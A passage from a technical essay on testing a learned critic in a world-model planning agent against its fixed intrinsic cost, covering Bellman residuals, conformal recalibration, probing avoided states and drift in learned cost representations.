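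The failures that Sommer and Schilling examined came from the world model. On the cube task, when the gripper missed the cube, LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. The plan would then fail even if a critic correctly valued holding the cube. The researchers ran the planner, trained the world model on what happened, and retrained the planner. Success at the shorter distance rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. They say this reduced the planner's exploitation of the world model's errors but did not eliminate it.

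### Measuring error where the planner searches

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, come closest to measuring divergence at the states a planner selects. Despite the name, their critic is a frozen world model that scores plans by predicted distance to a subgoal. Using a simulated ant-like robot in a maze, they ran each plan's actions, encoded the resulting image and compared its actual distance to the subgoal with the predicted one.

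The first test tracked a gradient planner at 720 states. The actual squared distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of search, then stalled, and was 23.4 after 90 steps. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

At 300 states, they then compared eight plans from each of three sources: the gradient planner, recorded actions from similar states, and a network trained to propose plans for a given goal.

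| Source of plans | Rank correlation of predicted and actual distance | Average underestimate | Actual distance of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner | −0.03 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The same world model could rank ordinary plans to some extent, but not the plans the gradient planner had found. This is partly expected, because the planner found all eight by searching for low predictions, and there may have been little real difference between them. That similarity doesn't explain why the model's average underestimate was about nine times as large for these plans as for recorded actions.

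Liu and colleagues conclude that planners should use the world model mainly to compare plans and leave most of the generation to another network. An error that shifts every prediction equally doesn't affect a comparison, whereas a gradient planner follows any slope in the error. At the 720 states, choosing among 100 proposed plans without gradient steps gave an actual distance of 20.2, better than any stage of the gradient search they tested. An optional refinement takes a few gradient steps but penalizes distance from the proposed plan. The method uses no uncertainty estimate, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement would have flagged the plans with the largest underestimates.

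None of these studies reports the gap between a learned critic's predictions at the states a planner chose and the total hardwired cost that followed, or whether any uncertainty estimate tracked that gap. But Sommer and Schilling show that in the two-room task their critic reflected the remaining cost to the goal better than latent distance did. Destrade and colleagues have a fixed cost and a simulator, so they could measure the gap by running the agent from the chosen states and counting its steps to the goal.

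## Can the critic be checked against the fixed cost directly?

With a hardwired cost, engineers can test the critic more directly than any estimate of uncertainty allows. They can compute the intrinsic cost at every state the agent visits, which they can't do with human judgement, and compare each of the critic's predictions with the sum of the costs that follow it. This shows how far the critic is from the intrinsic cost, but not whether that cost reflects what people want.

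### Predicted and realised cost

When the agent reaches a state $s_0$, the engineers store the critic's prediction $V(s_0)$. The agent carries on, and they record the intrinsic cost of each state it passes through. After $T$ steps, the realised cost is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c(s_t)$$

and the prediction's error on this run is $V(s_0) - G$. Over many runs from $s_0$, the average error approaches the divergence, provided that $T$ is large and the agent's behaviour stays the same.

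In the random version of the ramp, the robot ends up in the ditch half of the time and otherwise returns to the yard. A run costs 4 if it ends in the ditch and 1 if it ends in the yard, so the true cost averages 2.5. Suppose the critic predicts 1, and engineers send the robot down 25 times. It ends up in the ditch 14 times, so the average realised cost is (14 × 4 + 11 × 1)/25 = 2.68. Individual runs have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which gives the average a standard error of 1.5/√25 = 0.3. The estimated divergence is 1 − 2.68 = −1.68, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.3 to −1.1, so the critic is clearly too favourable. Measuring the divergence to within 0.1 would take about 900 runs.

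Repeating a run requires a way to return to exactly the same state. This is easy for a language model, whose state is the text written so far. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) samples several independent continuations of the same partial answer and compares the critic's estimate with their average result, because a critic can fit single outcomes without matching the true value.

A robot outside a simulator usually gets only one run from each state, so engineers must average the errors over many states, and errors of opposite sign cancel. Squaring the errors first doesn't solve this, because random variation between runs then counts as error, and Afrin and Shihab's correction for it requires two independent runs from each state.

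### Why consistent predictions can still be wrong

The Bellman residual is a faster check. It compares the critic's prediction with the present cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$\varepsilon(s) = V(s) - \left(c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right)$$

The true cost has a residual of zero everywhere. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that a small residual nevertheless says little about the size of a critic's error. Since the true cost satisfies the equation exactly, subtracting it leaves

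$$\varepsilon(s) = d(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[d(s')]$$

Errors in the same direction at successive states therefore cancel. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the critic is 100 too low everywhere, the residual is only −1. If the average absolute residual over the states a policy visits is 1, the average absolute error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose the robot's records contain the step from the ramp to the ditch but nothing after it, and the critic predicts 0 for both states.

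| State | Critic's prediction | True cost | Divergence | Residual | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 − (0 + ½ × 0) = 0 | Yes |
| Ditch | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 − (4 + ½ × 0) = −4 | No |

The only residual that the engineers can compute is zero. Any prediction $x$ for the ramp would also give zero, as long as the critic predicted $2x$ for the ditch. Conversely, if the critic correctly predicted 4 for the ramp but 0 for the ditch, the ramp would have a residual of 4 and no divergence.

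Residuals do contain the right information if engineers add them up, with their signs, along a real run. If $\delta_t$ is the residual computed from the step the agent actually took at time $t$, all the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \delta_t = V(s_0) - G - \gamma^T V(s_T)$$

The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so the sum approaches the prediction's error on that run. For the critic that is 100 too low everywhere, residuals of −1 at every step add up to −100. Engineers lose this information when they average the residuals' sizes or leave out part of the run.

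Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics on five simulated robot tasks, estimating the true values by running the policy. The table shows results on a humanoid task for two critics, one trained to minimise the residual directly and the other trained on ordinary bootstrapped targets. It gives value error as a fraction of the average true value.

| Training method | Source of the data | Mean squared residual | Value error |
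|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the residual | The policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Minimise the residual | A very noisy version of it | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Bootstrapped targets | The policy itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Bootstrapped targets | A very noisy version of it | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, the critic with the far smaller residual had over six times the value error of the other. But among critics trained by the same method, the residual's average size correlated strongly with value error when the data came from the policy itself. Engineers could therefore use the residual to monitor one critic on data from its policy, but not to certify a critic or compare critics trained by different methods.

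The same problem occurs in language-model training. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a model on 1,460 mathematics problems and measured how much of the variation in the critic's targets its predictions explained. When the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, this figure quickly approached 100% while training remained unstable. When they instead trained the critic on observed outcomes and measured it against those, the figure became more reasonable and training became more stable. The multi-horizon test of Filos and colleagues has a similar weakness because it also compares predictions with other predictions.

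### Using the records to recalibrate

Engineers can use records of realised cost to correct the critic's predictions or its uncertainty. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) corrects the predictions. The method groups states by predicted value, compares each group's prediction with its average one-step target, and fits a curve that maps old predictions to new ones. Repeating this with the new predictions corrects errors of scale, such as a critic whose predictions are half the true cost everywhere.

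They call this kind of calibration a minimal requirement, because errors within a group can cancel. The earlier critics could meet this requirement even though they output 2.25 for every ramp, whether it led to a ditch or a landing. No curve can correct them, because a curve gives the same output to every state with the same prediction.

Conformal prediction, introduced earlier as a way to set alarm thresholds, can recalibrate the uncertainty. For each recorded run $i$, engineers divide the size of the error by the uncertainty the critic reported:

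$$a_i = \frac{|V(s_i) - G_i|}{u(s_i)}$$

With 99 runs, they sort these ratios and take the 90th smallest, $q$. Suppose a new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely. Then its realised cost lies within $q\,u(s)$ of the prediction with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the critic is. In effect, $q$ is a measured value for the penalty multiplier $\kappa$, which designers otherwise have to guess.

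The guarantee is for the cost of a single run, so $q$ also grows with the randomness of the world. The guarantee also holds only on average over states. Plan C from the earlier example had an error of 6 and a reported spread of 0.2, a ratio of 30. If such plans make up 1% of the records, the 90th smallest ratio will probably be far below 30. Since $q$ multiplies every uncertainty equally, it can't correct a critic that is confident where it is wrong.

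Some methods avoid waiting for realised costs by testing the critic partly against its own predictions. *UNIQ* rescales an ensemble's disagreement using Bellman residuals on held-out data. Removing the rescaling lowered the score on one hopping-robot dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, although that comparison used a single training run. But if the ensemble were wrong by similar amounts at successive states, the residuals would be small and the calibration would miss the error. The paper describes the result as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state.

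Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, add up the observed rewards for $k$ steps and fill in the rest with a sample from a learned distribution of returns. A larger $k$ relies less on the learned model but requires longer recordings. With $k = 1$, the ramp's substitute cost would be 0 plus half of what the model predicts for the ditch. If that prediction is also 0, the records won't show the error.

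### When the agent chooses by the calibrated score

As Ma and Zhao found, a conformal guarantee can fail for the cases an optimiser selects. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset on which prediction sets were supposed to miss the true label 1% of the time. Sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong more than 30% of the time.

Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by calibrating only on comparable cases. They swap each calibration case into the new case's place and keep it only if the selection rule would have chosen it. The cases they keep are exchangeable with the selected one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise computes the threshold from selected points only. This approach suits a planner that picks from a fixed pool of plans. A gradient planner builds plans unlike any in the records, so perhaps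 no calibration case would pass. The method could then only return an interval containing every possible value.

Another approach is to make the bounds hold for every candidate at once. Zou and colleagues calibrate each action before ranking and divide the allowed failure probability among the candidates, which works even if the candidates' errors are correlated. Their proof assumes that the critics' errors have bounded bias and well-behaved tails. Doing the same with conformal prediction for 300 candidates and a total failure probability of 5% requires at least 5,999 calibration runs that resemble the candidates, because each bound may fail only once in 6,000 cases.

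Recalibration changes the agent's behaviour too, which changes the data. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In their example, a car keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path, but the pedestrian reacts to how the car drives. They begin with a wide margin, drive, measure how far pedestrians stray from the prediction, and compute a new margin $q_j$. Before changing the driving policy from $\pi_j$ to $\pi_{j+1}$, they widen the margin to allow for the pedestrian's reaction:

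$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

Here $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's controls. If pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres and the new policy could shift their paths by at most 0.3 metres, the next margin would be 1.5 metres. Two later papers, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also add an allowance for the change in policy.

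The method suits systems that respond smoothly. At the top of a ramp, a tiny change in steering can determine whether the robot ends up in the ditch, so a valid $\beta$ for its future cost could be very large.

Adaptive conformal methods don't need this limit. They widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near a target. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider such time-averaged guarantees undesirable for safety. With a 5% target, an agent could make 1,000 decisions and all 50 permitted misses could occur on the few occasions when it left familiar ground.

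Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, write that using calibrated sets to select a policy "nullifies coverage guarantees". They therefore calibrate the choice of policy itself. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, and limit how much more often the agent may take any action than the safe policy would:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) \propto \min\left(\pi_t(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\right)$$

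$\beta$ is the limit on that ratio. With $\beta$ = 3, an action that the safe policy takes 1% of the time gets at most 3%, before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm estimates each candidate's risk by reweighting data from earlier policies, starting with the safe one. It raises $\beta$ step by step and stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the unseen next case, exceeds the user's tolerance.

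The risk could be any bounded loss, such as a loss of 1 whenever the realised cost exceeds the critic's prediction by more than a set margin. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss stays below the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much a single data point can change $\beta$. The guarantee holds on average over situations, so it doesn't bound the loss for a particular action. It also requires the probability of each action, which a planner that always takes the lowest-cost plan doesn't supply.

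### What the records leave out

Realised costs are known only after an action is taken. In the example with 25 runs, the engineers found out that the critic was too favourable when the robot ended up in the ditch 14 times.

Long horizons add a delay. If no state costs more than 4 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total can reach 400, and the unseen remainder is guaranteed to be below 1% of that only after 459 steps. If the critic keeps training during those steps, the agent's behaviour changes and the realised cost comes from a mixture of policies. Long recordings contain fewer independent tests than they seem to, because the totals for successive states include nearly all the same costs. Gan and colleagues reduce this overlap by sampling their calibration points at random from many recordings.

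A dangerously low prediction can sometimes be disproved before the run ends. If costs are never negative, the sum so far is a lower limit on the run's total. On the original ramp, the sum reaches 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 as soon as the robot is in the ditch, which already disproves the prediction of 0. A prediction that is too high takes longer to disprove. In LeCun's design, pleasure can have a negative intrinsic cost, according to a passage quoted by Byrnes, so engineers would have to subtract from the sum the most that later negative costs could reduce it.

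Imagined runs seem to avoid both the harm and the delay. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) points out that the agent in LeCun's design knows its cost function, so it can predict future costs without acting. If $\hat J$ is the total cost of runs simulated by the world model, then

$$V - J^\pi = (V - \hat J) + (\hat J - J^\pi)$$

A check that uses imagined states measures only the first bracket, so, like the multi-horizon test, it detects no error when the world model and the critic are wrong in compatible ways. The memory in LeCun's design can hold most of what a check on real states needs, but engineers would have to label the imagined states and exclude them from the comparison.

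An uncertainty penalty creates a further gap because it keeps the agent away from the states whose costs would reveal the critic's errors. Recalibration can then undo the penalty's protection. The four critics from earlier gave the ramp a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the robot stayed in the yard only if $\kappa$ was above 3. Suppose designers start with $\kappa$ = 4. The robot avoids the ramp and visits only familiar places, where the errors are normally distributed with the reported spread. The 90% conformal multiplier from those records is about 1.6, which is correct for the states they cover. If the designers adopt it, the ramp's penalised cost falls to 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. Taking the ramp then appears to cost 1 + ½ × 1.3 = 1.65, compared with 2 for waiting, so the robot takes the ramp and rolls into the ditch.

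Reweighting the records can't fill this gap. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new situation. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), its guarantee is exact when engineers know how much more common each case has become. But the method requires every new case to be of a kind that could have appeared in the calibration data, so reweighting visits to the yard can't make up for having no visits to the ramp.

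### Probing the states the agent avoids

Only data from elsewhere can remove the uncertainty about the ramp, so someone has to collect those data deliberately. Engineers could attach the robot to a winch, let it roll down once and pull it out after a step or two in the ditch. The trip would do little harm and would show that the prediction was wrong. Such probes are practical when people can limit or reverse the harm, or can use a cheap copy of the robot. They are least practical for irreversible outcomes, where a reliable critic is most needed.

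Prinster and colleagues tested a limited version of such probing. On three datasets, covering robot-arm movement, aerofoils and healthcare use, a model chose its own training examples, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers marked some examples as forbidden, using a rule that made uncertain examples more likely to be off limits. Their method kept the rate of violations at the 20% target while the model's error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the limit. This suggests that an agent can investigate uncertain cases at a controlled risk. However, choosing a forbidden row in a table harms nothing, and a 20% violation rate would be far too high for a robot near people.

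Probing only where uncertainty is high would also miss plan C, which had a low reported spread and a large error. A better list of targets would include the plans the planner would choose without the penalty and those it ranks highest with it. Engineers can generate this list in simulation and then test a random sample of the plans under supervision. If 299 randomly chosen probes reveal no serious underestimate, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the plans on the list have one. The result applies only to that list, and changing the critic or the planner produces a new list.

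### When the reference itself moves

All these comparisons assume that the intrinsic cost gives the same situation the same score over time. Byrnes raised the problem that the score can change even when the cost function is fixed, if its input is a learned representation that keeps changing. If an encoder $E$ turns a situation $x$ into a state, its cost is $c(E(x))$, and retraining $E$ can change that cost even though $c$ stays the same.

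Suppose the encoder maps the ditch to (1, 0) and the yard to (0, ¼), and the hardwired cost is 4 times the sum of the two numbers. The ditch then has a cost of 4 and the yard a cost of 1, as before. After further training, the encoder maps the ditch to (1, −1) and leaves the yard unchanged, so the ditch now has a cost of 0. A critic retrained on the new costs will learn to predict 0 for the ditch, as if it were harmless. That prediction will match the realised costs, so the check will show no divergence.

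This might not show up in the world model's accuracy. Sommer and Schilling's change of coordinates, described earlier, shows that two encoders can both allow perfect predictions while arranging the states differently. A cost computed from particular coordinates can therefore change while every prediction error stays at zero.

Drift can also make a good critic look bad. If engineers stored a prediction before the update and added up the costs after it, the apparent error is

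$$V_{\text{old}} - J_{\text{new}} = (V_{\text{old}} - J_{\text{old}}) + (J_{\text{old}} - J_{\text{new}})$$

The first bracket is the critic's divergence before the update, and the second is how much the reference moved. In the example, a critic that correctly predicted 8 for the ditch would appear 8 too high.

Engineers can check whether the reference itself has moved by keeping raw sensor recordings of a fixed set of situations, including some that are clearly bad. After each update, they encode the recordings again and compare the intrinsic costs with the old ones. If the ditch's cost has fallen from 4 to 0, the reference has moved, whatever the critic predicts. This check covers only the kinds of situation in the set, so a cost could still drift in others.

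Computing the cost from a frozen copy of the encoder would stop the drift, but the cost could then never reflect anything the agent later learned to perceive. The world model would also have to predict states in the frozen format so that the planner could score imagined futures. Sensors offer a partial solution for costs such as battery charge or motor temperature, because engineers can measure these directly on real runs and compare them with the costs computed from the learned state. No sensor measures human pain, so detecting drift in that cost would again depend on human judgement.
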